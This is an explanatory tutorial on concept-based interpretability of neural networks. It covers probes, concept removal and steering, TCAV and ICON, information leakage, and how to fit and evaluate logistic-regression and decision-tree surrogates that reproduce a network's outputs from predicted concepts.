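Comparing the results with those from removing random directions does not control for damage to correlated concepts. If most birds with red wings also have crests, the directions that predict red wings will partly encode crests, and removing them will damage both concepts. An analyst should therefore retrain the probes for the other concepts after the removal to check for this damage. The problem is especially severe for CUB's cleaned labels, which depend only on the species. Erasing "wing colour" until no probe can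 predict it will probably make species harder to distinguish, so the network could get worse at naming birds even if it does not use wing colour to do so.

Removing a probe's direction can also have no effect because of how the analyst trained the probe. When a probe learns from rescaled entries, converting its weights back to the original scale gives large weights to entries that barely vary. In a pretrained Mamba model, the resulting direction carried no more variance than a random one. Removing it reduced above-chance accuracy by 0.02%, whereas removing the larger set of directions eliminated most of that accuracy.

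If a new probe can no longer find the concept and the network still works, the network did not need a linearly readable version of the concept at that layer. In one run of the odd-or-even task, removing 23 directions left a new probe at 51.4% accuracy, close to chance, and the network lost no accuracy. The network could still have used a non-linear version of the concept, which these probes cannot detect.

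### Steering and the TCAV score

Steering adds a concept instead of removing it. In the experiments by Sadeghi and Becker, the new activations are

h′ = h + s‖h‖w

where w is the concept's direction with length 1 and s sets the strength. If a push towards "positive review" makes positive words more likely, the output is sensitive to that direction. A strong enough push in almost any direction will change the output somehow, so a fair test also needs a measure of side effects. Sadeghi and Becker used neutral sentences and measured how much the push changed the model's predictions for the next word:

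K = average of KL(p₀ ‖ p₁) over the neutral sentences

Here p₀ and p₁ are the next-word probabilities without and with the push, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL is zero when the two are identical. The comparison between directions used strengths that gave the same K.

In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the directions that worked best for steering were closer to the difference of class means than the best probe direction was. In the earlier example of a concept that raises two entries by 1 each, a probe corrected for spread gives the noisier entry a hundredth of the other's weight, so steering along these weights hardly changes the noisier entry. If later layers use that entry, steering will have little effect. If steering along a probe direction fails, an analyst should try the difference of means before concluding that the network ignores the concept.

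The effect also depends on the input. Sadeghi and Becker pushed three language models towards "unknown" on trivia questions. This raised the rate at which the models declined to answer by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where their wrong answers varied between attempts, but by only 2 to 5 points where they kept giving the same wrong answer. An average over all questions would hide this difference.

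A large push may produce activations that never occur in normal use, so it shows that the network can respond to a concept but not that it usually does. TCAV considers an extremely small push instead. For an image with activations a, Kim and colleagues define the sensitivity of a class score g to a concept as

S(x) = ∇g(a) · v

where v is the concept's direction with length 1. The gradient ∇g(a) says how fast the score changes with each entry of the activations, so S(x) is the rate at which it rises when the activations move towards the concept. The TCAV score then counts how often this rate is positive:

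TCAV score = (number of images in the class with S(x) > 0) / (number of images in the class)

If moving a layer's activations towards "striped" raises the zebra score for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8. The size of each increase does not count, so a concept that raises the zebra score slightly on all 100 photographs gets a higher TCAV score than one that raises it greatly on 80. At a layer followed only by a linear output, the gradient is the same for every image, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1.

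Random images also produce a direction, and its TCAV score may look meaningful. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the concept's direction many times, typically 500, each time against a different set of random images. They accept a concept only if a t-test shows that its average score differs from 0.5. This removes unstable directions, but a misleading direction can still pass if it is stable. For example, if all the striped pictures show animals on grass, the direction for "striped" will include grass in every run.

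### Toxicity in the probe and in the next word

A network can also compute a concept that has little to do with its output. Palit and colleagues looked for such cases in language models using a transcoder, a second network that imitates part of each layer with a large set of features, few of them active at a time. For each prompt, they traced the features that contributed to a probe's score and, separately, those that contributed to the model's choice of next token. They then removed the features found only in the first trace, only in the second, or in both.

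The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B, averaged over 50 prompts per concept. Each concept was tested at the layer where its probe score rises most steeply. The percentages show how often the next token changed.

| Concept | Original probe score | Without probe-only features | Without output-only features | Without shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
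| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Several steps of reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |

For toxicity, removing about 190 probe-only features cut the score by 60% and never changed the next token, while removing about 350 output-only features changed the token every time and left the score almost unchanged. The same pattern holds for sentiment and for reasoning, where the original score is negative and removal moves it towards zero. The separation is weaker for truthfulness. Removing its probe-only features changed a quarter of the tokens, and removing the shared features cut the score by 93% and changed two thirds of the tokens.

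In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the toxicity probe's own features lowered the score from 0.43 to −0.10, again without changing any tokens. The truthfulness result for that model is uninformative because the truthfulness probe was barely better than chance and had only about 11 features of its own.

Palit and colleagues conclude that detecting a concept and choosing a token rely on separate mechanisms. Their grouping of the features makes some separation likely from the start, because probe-only features are defined as those missing from the trace of the next token. The shared features are better evidence of whether the model uses toxicity. Removing them lowered the toxicity score more than removing the probe-only features did, and it changed the next token in 38% of cases, so part of what the probe reads does affect the output. The experiment also counts only changes in the most likely next token,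 so it would miss any effect of toxicity on the probabilities of other tokens or on the rest of the reply.

The traces also show what the probes respond to. The most informative feature for sentiment appeared in 87 of 100 prompts and was about equally active on positive and negative reviews, so it probably detects film reviews in general. One important feature for truthfulness responds to place names, and many of the false statements in the data put a city in the wrong country. A surrogate that used the probes' scores as "sentiment" and "truthfulness" would therefore depend partly on subject matter.

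### Why testing concepts one at a time can mislead

Suppose a network identifies birds by their crests and discards wing colour. In the test photographs, 90% of crested birds and 10% of uncrested birds have red wings. A probe that reads only the crest can predict "red wing" with 90% accuracy, so when wing colour is tested by itself, the network seems to represent it. But if the analyst looks only at crested birds, the probe gives the same answer for all of them and cannot tell which have red wings.

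Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, developed a method that considers all concepts together. It measures how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains once the others are taken into account. The true task label, such as "melanoma", counts as one more concept. The method works as follows:

1. Find the weighted sum of concepts and the weighted sum of activations that vary together most strongly.
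2. Subtract what this pair accounts for and look for the next pair, stopping when a new pair adds less than 1% of the total association.
3. Within each pair, rank the concepts by weight. Credit the top one with all the variation it explains, and each later one only with what the concepts above it do not explain.
4. Add up each concept's credit over all pairs.

The shares of all concepts, the task label and an unexplained remainder sum to 1. A large remainder means that the list of concepts is incomplete or that the layer encodes the concepts non-linearly.

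Rane and colleagues first used simulated brain images, for which they could compute the right answer by intervening on the program that generated them. Of 100 concepts, 85 had no influence on the networks' activations. On an error scale from 0 (perfect match) to 1 (complete disagreement), ICON scored 0.34 and 0.22 in the last two internal layers, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. When the researchers then raised the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes assigned to the irrelevant ones grew by a factor of 8 to 12, while the importance that ICON assigned to them grew by a factor of at most 1.2.

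A test on skin-cancer images is closer to a real audit. Rane and colleagues trained a network on images without an artificial microscope-lens mark, so it could not have learned to rely on the mark. They then audited it with images in which the mark often appeared together with melanoma. As the correlation between mark and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94, the linear probe's score for the mark rose to as much as 12% of the total for all concepts, while ICON's stayed below 1% in the last two layers. ICON did detect the mark in networks trained to rely on it. When 90% of the melanoma training images carried the mark, its share of ICON's total at the output was 43%.

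They also studied a network that predicted binge drinking from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, where chance is 50%. The probes pointed to sex, body-mass index and several other health-related concepts, but ICON attributed the output mainly to sex. When they retrained the network on a subset in which sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated, its accuracy fell to 53.3%. This supports ICON's result, though the smaller training set may have caused some of the drop.

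For a network that estimates age from brain scans, ICON attributed about 77% of the variation in the output to true age and left 22% unexplained. A separate statistical test found that the output depended on three concepts beyond age, the same three that ICON had ranked highest after age. Employment status and sex, which the probes had ranked highest after age, were not among them.

ICON can miss a weaker concept that the network also uses, because its ranking rule gives all shared variation to the strongest concept. A concept may also matter a great deal while explaining little of the variation, as the direction for invented answers did in Lee and colleagues' language models. Rane and colleagues recommend following ICON with targeted tests, which could include interventions on the activations.

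### The order of the checks

The comparisons that leave the network unchanged are cheapest, so they come first.

1. **Compare the probe with an input-only baseline and an untrained network.** If either does about as well, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the network learned the concept. The analyst should look for giveaways in the examples, such as vocabulary or background, and retrain the probe. A surrogate can still match the network's outputs using such a concept, but its rules may describe the inputs instead of the network's computation.
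2. **Run a control task that matches the likely shortcut**, such as random labels for each word or species. If selectivity is low, a linear or smaller probe may help. If it stays low, the concept's name may be wrong. When "wing colour" is mostly a lookup from the species, a surrogate that uses it is partly copying the network's answer.
3. **Test correlated concepts together**, with ICON or by holding one constant while testing the other. If wing colour is readable only through the crest, the analyst should leave it out of the surrogate or combine the two into one concept. Otherwise the surrogate may give wing colour a weight that belongs to the crest.
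4. **Steer the concept at the chosen layer, or compute its TCAV score.** If nothing happens, the analyst can try the difference of means and an earlier layer. A concept that never affects the output can stay in the surrogate as a predictor, but nobody should read its weight as a reason for the network's decision.
5. **Remove the concept, then retrain its probe and the probes for the other concepts.** If a new probe can still read the concept, an unchanged output says nothing about whether the network needs it. If the other concepts have suffered, a changed output could be due to them. But if only this concept is gone and the outputs stay the same, the network does not need it in that form at that layer. The surrogate should then read it from an earlier layer where removing it does change the output, or leave it out.

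## Fitting a logistic regression or a decision tree from concepts to outputs

After these checks, the analyst has a concept predictor p̂ and a list of concepts worth keeping. The missing part is the surrogate q̂, which turns the predicted concepts into the network's output. Kazhdan and colleagues tried both a logistic regression and a decision tree. Fitting either one takes the same four steps:

1. Run every available input through the network once. Record the class the network outputs and the concept values that p̂ predicts from the activations.
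2. Set aside a test set of inputs that play no part in training the probes, choosing the layers or fitting the surrogate.
3. Fit q̂ to the other inputs, with the predicted concepts as its inputs and the network's outputs as its targets. Hold back some of these inputs to choose settings such as the depth of a tree.
4. Run the extracted model on the test set and count how often it agrees with the network.

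Only the probes need concept labels. The surrogate learns from predicted concepts and recorded outputs, so unlabelled inputs are as useful to it as labelled ones. In the dSprites experiments, only 100 images had concept labels, but Kazhdan and colleagues fitted q̂ on all the training images.

Reusing the network's training images is convenient but has two drawbacks. First, a probe does better on examples it was trained on than on new ones, as the gorilla probes did, so a surrogate fitted to the same examples may give a concept more weight than it should have on new inputs. Second, the network tends to make few mistakes on its own training images, which leaves the surrogate few errors to learn from. Fitting q̂ on photographs that neither the network nor the probes have trained on avoids both problems.

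### Why the targets are the network's outputs

Suppose a network outputs "cardinal" for every bird with a red wing, but one in ten of these birds is a tanager. A tree fitted to the true species would split on wing colour and then on beak shape, which separates tanagers from cardinals. A tree fitted to the network's outputs would split only on wing colour, because the network doesn't separate the two species by beak shape. The missing split explains why the network confuses them.

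The reverse mistake is to treat a surrogate of the network as a guide to the data. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measured how closely linear surrogates could match networks that predict numbers. In several cases the surrogate matched the network well but predicted the true values worse than a linear model fitted directly to the data. Someone who wants to know which features distinguish bird species should therefore fit a model to the true labels and present it as a model of birds.

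CME uses the network's top class as the target, but an analyst can use the network's probabilities instead. If the network gives one photograph a 51% probability of being a cardinal and another 99%, the top class is cardinal for both, and only the probabilities distinguish them.

### Multinomial logistic regression

A multinomial logistic regression gives every class its own set of weights:

probability of class y = exp(w_y·ĉ + b_y) / Σ_u exp(w_u·ĉ + b_u)

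Here ĉ is the list of predicted concept values, and the sum runs over all classes u. The formula is the same as for a probe that predicts a concept with several values, except that the input is ĉ instead of activations. The surrogate outputs the class with the highest probability.

With 112 concepts and 200 species there are 22,400 weights, too many for anyone to read. Fitting therefore usually includes a penalty on the weights:

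−(1/n) · Σ log(probability of f(xᵢ)) + λ · Σ |w|

This is the same kind of loss as for the probes. Here the target is the network's output, and the L1 penalty sets many weights to exactly zero. A larger λ leaves fewer nonzero weights. If five remain per species, a person who wants to know when the surrogate outputs "cardinal" can start with a list of five concepts.

The L1 penalty controls the number of nonzero weights only indirectly. An analyst can instead set a limit, such as five per species, and search for the best weights within it. This is much harder to compute, but the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* reports that solvers have found provably best solutions for linear regressions with hundreds to a few thousand features. It also covers scoring systems, which restrict the weights to small whole numbers so that a person can add them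 up by hand. Hospitals use such scores to estimate the risk of death in intensive care.

#### How to read a coefficient

Suppose the weights for "red wing" are 2.0 for cardinal, 1.5 for tanager and −1.0 for sparrow. If a bird's predicted value for red wing changes from 0 to 1 and its other concept values stay the same, the odds of cardinal against sparrow grow by a factor of

exp(2.0 − (−1.0)) = exp(3) ≈ 20

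The odds of cardinal against tanager grow by a factor of only exp(0.5) ≈ 1.6. A large positive weight therefore doesn't mean that the concept separates a class from all the others. Adding 10 to the red-wing weight of every class would leave all the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between the classes' weights.

A weight of zero is also easy to misread. *Concept Tree* (Renard, Woloszko and colleagues, 2019) points out that L1-penalised models tend to keep one of a group of correlated features and discard the rest, and that a small change in the training data can change which one they keep. If most red-winged birds in the data have crests, "crest" may get a weight of zero even though it predicts the output almost as well as "red wing". Refitting the regression on several random samples of the inputs shows which weights are stable.

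Explaining a single prediction takes one more step. With yes-or-no concepts, an absent concept has the value 0 and seems to contribute nothing. But the absence of a common feature can be informative. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, compares each concept with its average:

contribution of concept j to class y = w_yj · (ĉⱼ − average of ĉⱼ)

Suppose 60% of birds have a typical perching shape, and this concept has a weight of −2 for "swallow". For a bird without that shape, the concept contributes −2 · (0 − 0.6) = +1.2. Park used this formula on a concept bottleneck model that ends in a multinomial logistic regression. For a photograph of a bank swallow, nearly all the large contributions came from absent concepts, including a perching shape, rounded wings and black upperparts.

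### Decision trees

A decision tree sorts inputs by one concept at a time. The standard algorithm, CART (Classification and Regression Trees), starts with all the inputs in one group and looks for the concept that best separates the network's outputs. It commonly measures how mixed a group is by the Gini impurity

G = 1 − Σ p_y²

where p_y is the share of the group for which the network outputs class y. G is 0 if all the outputs are the same. A split on a concept improves the impurity by

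Δ = G − (n_yes/n)·G_yes − (n_no/n)·G_no

where n_yes and n_no are the numbers of inputs with and without the concept. CART chooses the split with the largest Δ.

For example, suppose the network has sorted 100 photographs into 40 cardinals and 60 sparrows. The impurity is 1 − 0.4² − 0.6² = 0.48. The analyst has two concepts to choose from.

| Concept | Photographs with it | Photographs without it | Δ |
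|---|---|---|---|
| Red wing | 36 cardinals, 4 sparrows | 4 cardinals, 56 sparrows | 0.333 |
| Crest | 30 cardinals, 20 sparrows | 10 cardinals, 40 sparrows | 0.080 |

For red wings, the group with the concept has an impurity of 1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.18, and the group without it has 0.124. This gives

Δ = 0.48 − 0.4·0.18 − 0.6·0.124 ≈ 0.333

CART therefore splits on red wings first. It then splits each of the two groups the same way, considering every concept again. When it stops splitting a group, that group becomes a leaf, and the tree outputs the leaf's most common class.

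Without limits, CART keeps splitting until every leaf is pure or no concept can divide it further, and many of the later splits fit noise in the training data. Analysts usually set a maximum depth, a minimum number of examples per leaf, or both. A tree of depth d has at most 2^d leaves, so a tree of depth 5 has at most 32. A tree that can output all 200 CUB species needs at least 200 leaves, which requires a depth of at least 8.

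#### How to read a path

Each path from the top of the tree to a leaf is a list of conditions that must all hold, such as "red wing and no crest". When several leaves output the same class, the surrogate outputs that class if an input satisfies any one of their paths. A split below the top applies only to the inputs that reach it, so a split on crests in the red-winged branch doesn't show how crests affect the output for other birds.

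*REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) also assigns each leaf a fidelity, the estimated probability that the network gives the same output as the leaf. If the tree in the example stopped after one split, this would be 90% for the red-winged leaf and 93% for the other. Leaves in a larger tree can differ much more, so a reader should know whether a rule comes from a leaf with 99% fidelity or 60%. The analyst should measure these values on inputs not used to grow the tree.

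When a tree is too large to read, an analyst can query it with REASONX, which translates the tree's paths into constraints and accepts inputs with some values unspecified. For a tree that classifies birds, the analyst could fix "red wing", leave the beak shape unspecified, and ask which beak shapes lead to "cardinal".

#### The tree extracted from ResNet50

Chyung and colleagues grew their trees with the scikit-learn library's version of CART. They retrained only the last layer of ResNet50 to sort photographs into new classes. With four classes and 3,499 photographs, a tree of depth 5 agreed with the network on 91.3% of images. Deeper trees on the same layer did about as well.

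For both the four-class and the eight-class data, accuracy rose quickly as the maximum depth increased, then flattened beyond about ten levels. A tree of depth 10 can have up to 1,024 leaves, or about three photographs per leaf in the four-class data, which leaves little data for further splits. Fitting took no more than a few seconds once the network's activations were available. An analyst can therefore fit a tree at every depth, plot the agreement on validation data and choose the smallest tree close to the plateau.

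### What each surrogate expresses cheaply

A logistic regression adds up evidence from all the concepts at once, while a decision tree represents combinations of concepts as separate branches. A rule that is short in one model can therefore be long or impossible to express in the other. The table compares the two models on three rules, assuming that the predicted concepts are always correct.

| Rule the network follows | Logistic regression | Decision tree |
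|---|---|---|
| One class for each combination of 3 shapes and 6 sizes | Exact, with 162 weights | Exact, with 17 splits |
| "Yes" for exactly one of two concepts | Right in at most 3 of 4 cases | Exact, with 4 leaves |
| "Yes" for at least three of five concepts | Exact, with 5 equal weights | Exact, with 20 leaves |

#### Shape and size in dSprites

The first rule is Task 2 of dSprites. With one yes-or-no input for each shape and each size, the regression has nine inputs and 18 classes, so it has 9 × 18 = 162 weights. Only 36 of them need to be nonzero, because each class can have a weight of 10 for its own shape, 10 for its own size and 0 for every other input. The right class then scores 20, classes that share only the shape or only the size score 10, and the rest score 0.

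A tree needs at least one leaf for each class. Each split adds one leaf, so 18 leaves take 17 splits. Two splits separate the three shapes, and five more within each shape separate the six sizes (2 + 3 × 5 = 17). The tree has to repeat the size splits for every shape, but classifying a single image takes only a few of them. The tree that Kazhdan and colleagues extracted from the Task 2 network did distinguish the classes by shape and size.

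#### Exactly one of two concepts

Suppose the males of a species have red wings and no crest, the females have a crest and no red wings, and the network outputs this species for birds with exactly one of the two features. A logistic regression for this yes-or-no output computes w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + b and outputs "yes" if the result is above zero. To be right in all four cases, it would have to satisfy

- neither feature: b ≤ 0
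- only red wings: w₁ + b > 0
- only a crest: w₂ + b > 0
- both features: w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, or w₁ + w₂ + b > −b. Since b is at most zero, w₁ + w₂ + b must be positive, so the fourth condition cannot hold. A logistic regression can still match the network in three of the four cases. With w₁ = w₂ = 1 and b = −0.5, for instance, it is wrong only for birds with both features. If the four cases are equally common, the regression's fidelity is at most 75%, whatever its weights.

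Adding the product c₁c₂ as a third input with a weight of −2 makes this regression exact. But 112 concepts form 6,216 pairs, so the analyst needs some idea of which products to add.

A tree can express the rule with three splits and four leaves, but CART may have trouble finding that tree. If the four cases are equally common, splitting on either feature leaves both groups as mixed as before, so Δ is zero. Because CART evaluates only one split at a time, it would choose an irrelevant concept that happens to correlate slightly with the output.

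#### At least three of five concepts

Suppose a network flags a comment as abusive when it contains at least three of five warning signs. A logistic regression with a weight of 1 for each sign and an intercept of b = −2.5 gives a positive score in exactly these cases.

In a tree for "at least three of five signs", a path can end once three signs are known to be present or three are known to be absent. One path reaches its third present sign at the third split, three paths at the fourth, and six at the fifth. That makes ten leaves for "yes" and, likewise, ten for "no". Reordering the splits can't reduce the number of leaves, because the five signs are interchangeable. For "at least six of eleven", the tree would need 924 leaves and the regression 11 equal weights. A person reading the tree would also find it hard to see that the rule is just a count.

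So a low fidelity for one surrogate doesn't prove that the concepts are insufficient. The analyst should fit both before looking for other causes.

### Yes-or-no values or continuous scores

A probe outputs a probability such as 0.83. The analyst can round it to a yes or no before passing it to the surrogate, or pass it unchanged. Probabilities contain more detail, including how uncertain the probe is, and a surrogate that receives them often matches the network better. But some of the extra detail may be unrelated to the named concept.

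A concept list might include "red wing" but not "crest", while two equally common species both have red wings and only one has a crest. Crests often occur with red wings in the probe's training data, so the "red wing" probe also responds to crests, scoring 0.95 for the crested species and 0.80 for the other. If the scores are converted to yes-or-no values, both become "yes", so no surrogate can separate the species and fidelity on these birds is at most 50%. With continuous scores, a tree can split at 0.9 and reach 100%. The tree then seems to show that the network distinguishes the species by how red their wings are, although the difference is the crest.

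This is information leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, distinguishes two forms of it. Write I(A; B) for the mutual information, the amount that A reveals about B. Let Cᵢ be the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ its predicted score and Y the output. Then

- task leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)
- leakage between concepts: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

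Both cases occur in the example. In the first, the score for red wings contains more information about the output than the true wing colour does. In the second, the score contains more information about another concept, such as the crest, than the true colour does.

#### How much leakage can raise fidelity

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) warned that continuous concept scores encode additional information. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this with purpose-built data sets in which the concepts contain no information about the output. Models with continuous concept scores still reached high accuracy, while those with yes-or-no values reached only about 0.5, as expected with uninformative concepts.

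Park tested leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the images before training, so that "has wings" might be attached to a picture of a truck. The images came from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, so chance accuracy is 1%. A model with yes-or-no concepts scored 1.0%, while LF-CBM, which uses continuous concept scores, reached 65.3%, almost as much as with correct labels. LF-CBM resembles an extracted model because it adds concept predictors to an unchanged network and puts a sparse linear classifier on top.

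Some algebra shows how this is possible. Suppose all the probes are linear and read from the last layer before the output, and the surrogate receives their scores before σ squeezes them into probabilities. The scores are s = Va + d, where a is the list of activations and each row of V holds the weights of one probe. A logistic regression on these scores computes

Ws + b = (WV)a + (Wd + b)

In many networks the output layer is a multinomial logistic regression with scores Ua + e. If there are as many linearly independent probes as activations, some surrogate weights W make WV equal to U, where V holds the probe weights, and a suitable intercept b makes the constant terms match. The surrogate then reproduces the output layer exactly, whatever concepts the probes are supposed to detect. With 112 concepts and about 2,000 activations, an exact match is generally impossible, but the surrogate can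 still use any linear combination of the 112 probe directions.

Rounding the scores limits leakage without eliminating it. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes yes-or-no values as preventing leakage at the risk of losing useful detail, but the claim about leakage is too strong for a surrogate. If a "red wing" probe outputs "yes" whenever it detects a crest, the rounded value still leaks that information. Eight yes-or-no values can distinguish 2⁸ = 256 classes, so the 112 concepts in CUB could encode which of its 200 species an image shows. Park's shuffling test probably favours yes-or-no values, because a concept predictor trained on shuffled labels has nothing general to learn and should give nearly every image the same probability. Rounding removes the small differences that remain, but it doesn't remove information about crests from a probe that clearly detects them.

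#### Finding leakage in a surrogate

The simplest check for leakage is to fit the surrogate twice, once with rounded concept scores and once with continuous ones. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, made a similar comparison with decision trees that predict the true species in CUB, using only 45 concepts to imitate an incomplete list. The tree with yes-or-no concepts was 46.5% accurate, and the tree with probabilities was 55.6% accurate. Leakage may not explain the whole difference, because they fitted the first tree to true concept labels and the second to predicted probabilities, so the second could also adapt to the concept predictor's mistakes.

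Their method also shows where in a tree the leakage occurs. They first grow a tree on yes-or-no concepts. At each leaf, they then check whether the probabilities of the concepts already used on that path allow a further split, with the same minimum number of examples per leaf. If they do, the gain from the split estimates the leaked information:

leakage ≈ H(s) − (|s₁|/|s|)·H(s₁) − (|s₂|/|s|)·H(s₂)

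Here s is the set of examples at the leaf, s₁ and s₂ are the two parts, and H = −Σ p_y log₂ p_y is the entropy, another measure of how mixed a group is. In the example of the two red-winged species, entropy falls from 1 bit to 0, so the estimate is 1 bit. On handwritten digits described by length, width and thickness, the largest such gain was 0.230 bits, and accuracy on that path rose from 44.9% to 57.7%. A continuous score has many thresholds, and one will often seem to help by chance, so an analyst should recompute the gain on held-out data.

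Such splits can be difficult to interpret. With the available concepts, the CUB tree could not distinguish red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers. The added split separated them by whether the predicted probability of a solid breast pattern was below 70%. Ragkousis and Parbhoo regard this as a meaningful explanation, and the two species' breasts may differ in how solid they look. But the concept predictor could also be reacting to another difference between the species, and the tree doesn't show which difference it is reacting to.

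Another test, used in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), compares a linear classifier given the predicted concepts with one given the true concept labels. If the predicted concepts do better, they contain class information that the labels lack. This information may be legitimate, since a CUB label records what is typical of a species, whereas a probe can detect that the wing in a particular photograph is brown. For a surrogate, both classifiers would be fitted to the network's outputs.

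Park's test can also be used as a control for an extracted model. The analyst retrains the probes on shuffled concept labels and refits the surrogate. If its fidelity is still higher than that of always outputting the most common class, the difference must come from something other than the meaning of the concepts. The control is also useful with yes-or-no concept values, because weakly regularised probes will fit shuffled labels with arbitrary directions, and 112 arbitrary outputs may be enough to identify many species.

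#### Whether leakage is always harmful

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign. Concept lists are usually incomplete, so a concept bottleneck model that receives only the listed concepts will often be inaccurate. In one experiment with 22 CUB concepts, a model without leakage identified 47.6% of species correctly. A model whose final classifier also received 500 unnamed inputs reached 73.3%, and users could still correct its concepts.

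Both models had linear final classifiers, so Espinosa Zarlenga could compare their largest weights. On average, 4.31 of a species' five largest weights were on the same concepts in both models. Two versions of the model without leakage, trained from different random starting points, shared 4.45. The overlap was only 2.01 without additional training that rewarded correct outputs when all the listed concepts had their true values.

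The argument is reasonable for a model used to classify birds, but it applies poorly to a surrogate. A surrogate's high fidelity is supposed to be evidence that the named concepts account for the network's behaviour, and leakage raises fidelity without providing that evidence. Espinosa Zarlenga found a similar overlap when comparing other numbers of top weights, but comparing the largest weights does not measure the combined effect of the rest. Hundreds of small weights on unnamed inputs can together decide many outputs, and the 26-point gain in accuracy suggests that they did. The proposal's separation of named concepts from the remaining information is still useful for surrogates. An analyst can report the fidelity with yes-or-no concepts as the main result and the gain from continuous scores separately.

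### Other forms of surrogate

Several other models combine features of regressions and trees, or describe things that neither can express.

**Splits that count conditions.** TREPAN, the tree algorithm by Craven and Shavlik, allows splits of the form "at least m of these n conditions", so the rule about three of five warning signs takes a single split. Such splits can be hard to follow. For three conditions A, B and C, "at least two of three" means "(A or B) and (A or C) and (B or C)", and the case where the condition fails is even harder to picture. Renard and colleagues therefore restrict each split to conditions from one group of related variables, such as housing or the labour market. They tested this on 134 monthly indicators of the US economy, with a random forest (a collection of decision trees) as the model to explain. With up to three conditions per split, the grouped tree agreed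 with the forest on 76% of test cases and TREPAN on 72%. With single conditions, the figures were 65% and 74%. Agreement varied by several points between parts of the data, so neither method was clearly better. In CUB, the 28 attribute groups could be used to restrict splits in the same way.

**Rule lists** have the form "if red wing and cone-shaped beak, then cardinal; otherwise, if …". Each rule applies only to inputs that no earlier rule has covered, so a reader of the tenth rule has to remember the previous nine. The CORELS algorithm finds the best order for a fixed set of candidate rules and proves that no other order is better. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* notes that CORELS can handle hundreds of thousands of examples but only a small number of features. With 112 yes-or-no concepts, there are nearly 25,000 possible conditions on two concepts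 and 1.8 million on three.

Algorithms for **provably optimal trees** search for the best whole tree of a given size, so they can find the rule that exactly one of two concepts is present, which CART may miss. According to the same survey, several studies found optimal trees a few percentage points more accurate on new data than trees grown one split at a time. Finding them takes more computation, and one compromise is to optimise only the upper levels and grow the rest as CART does. In a decision diagram, branches can also merge again. For the rule "at least three of five signs", paths with the same number of signs present and absent so far can merge, so a diagram needs 9 splits where a tree needs 19.

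**Logic programs.** A list of concepts doesn't record how they are arranged. *Telling More with Concepts and Relations* (Finzel, Hilme and colleagues, 2024) used a data set of faces in which one class has the eyes, nose and mouth in their natural places and the other has them swapped around. The network told the classes apart almost perfectly, but a regression or tree that receives only the presence of each feature cannot, because both classes contain the same features.

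The CoReX method locates each concept in the image, computes spatial relations such as "right of" and "above", and learns logical rules that reproduce the network's outputs. For example, one rule is that an object is a teapot and not a vase if the spout is to the right of the handle. This rule applies only to teapots that face right, so others need further rules. CoReX takes its concepts from the network's own filters, and a person can name the concepts afterwards. To use relations with predefined concepts, an analyst would need probes that also locate each concept in the image.

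## Measuring fidelity and finding out why it is low

Fidelity is the share of held-out inputs on which the extracted model agrees with the network, and task accuracy is the share on which it agrees with the true label. Suppose a network names the right bird species in 80 of 100 photographs. Extracted model A gives the same answer in 78 of those 80, repeats 17 of the network's 20 mistakes and is wrong in the remaining five photographs. Model B also matches 78 of the 80, but it repeats only 3 of the mistakes and names the right species in 12 of the other 17. A has a fidelity of 95% and a task accuracy of 78%, while B has 81% and 90%. A is therefore the better explanation of the network, even though B classifies the birds more accurately.

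The two measures limit each other. If the network's accuracy is a and the extracted model's is b, both are right on at least a + b − 1 of the inputs, and exactly one of them is right on at least |a − b|. Therefore

a + b − 1 ≤ fidelity ≤ 1 − |a − b|

### Baselines

A fidelity of 95% can be excellent or worthless, depending on what a trivial model would score. Guessing evenly among K classes agrees with the network 1/K of the time. Always giving the network's most common output can do much better. If a comment filter flags 5% of comments, a surrogate that never flags anything has a fidelity of 95%. A real surrogate with 96% has then closed only a fifth of the remaining gap:

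(F − F₀) / (1 − F₀) = (0.96 − 0.95) / (1 − 0.95) = 0.2

where F is the surrogate's fidelity and F₀ the baseline's.

Another useful baseline is the true label. Someone who has never seen the network but identifies every bird correctly agrees with the network exactly as often as the network is right. The last baseline is a set of random concepts. The analyst replaces every probe's weights with random numbers, keeps the layers and the number of concepts the same, and refits the surrogate. If fidelity hardly drops, the meaning of the concepts contributed little to the original fidelity.

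### CME's results

The table sets the fidelities that Kazhdan and colleagues measured, averaged over five runs, beside two of these baselines.

| | dSprites Task 1 | dSprites Task 2 | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of classes | 3 | 18 | 200 |
| Even guessing | 33.3% | 5.6% | 0.5% |
| True labels | 100% | 100% | 82.7% |
| CME | 100.0% ± 0.0 | 99.3% ± 0.5 | 74.4% ± 3.1 |
| Concept bottleneck model | – | – | 77.5% ± 0.2 |
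| Net2Vec | 24.5% ± 3.6 | 38.3% ± 4.0 | 73.8% ± 2.8 |

Both dSprites networks are always right, so fidelity to them equals task accuracy. CME's near-perfect scores confirm that it found the objects' shape and size, but any other correct classifier would have matched these networks equally well.

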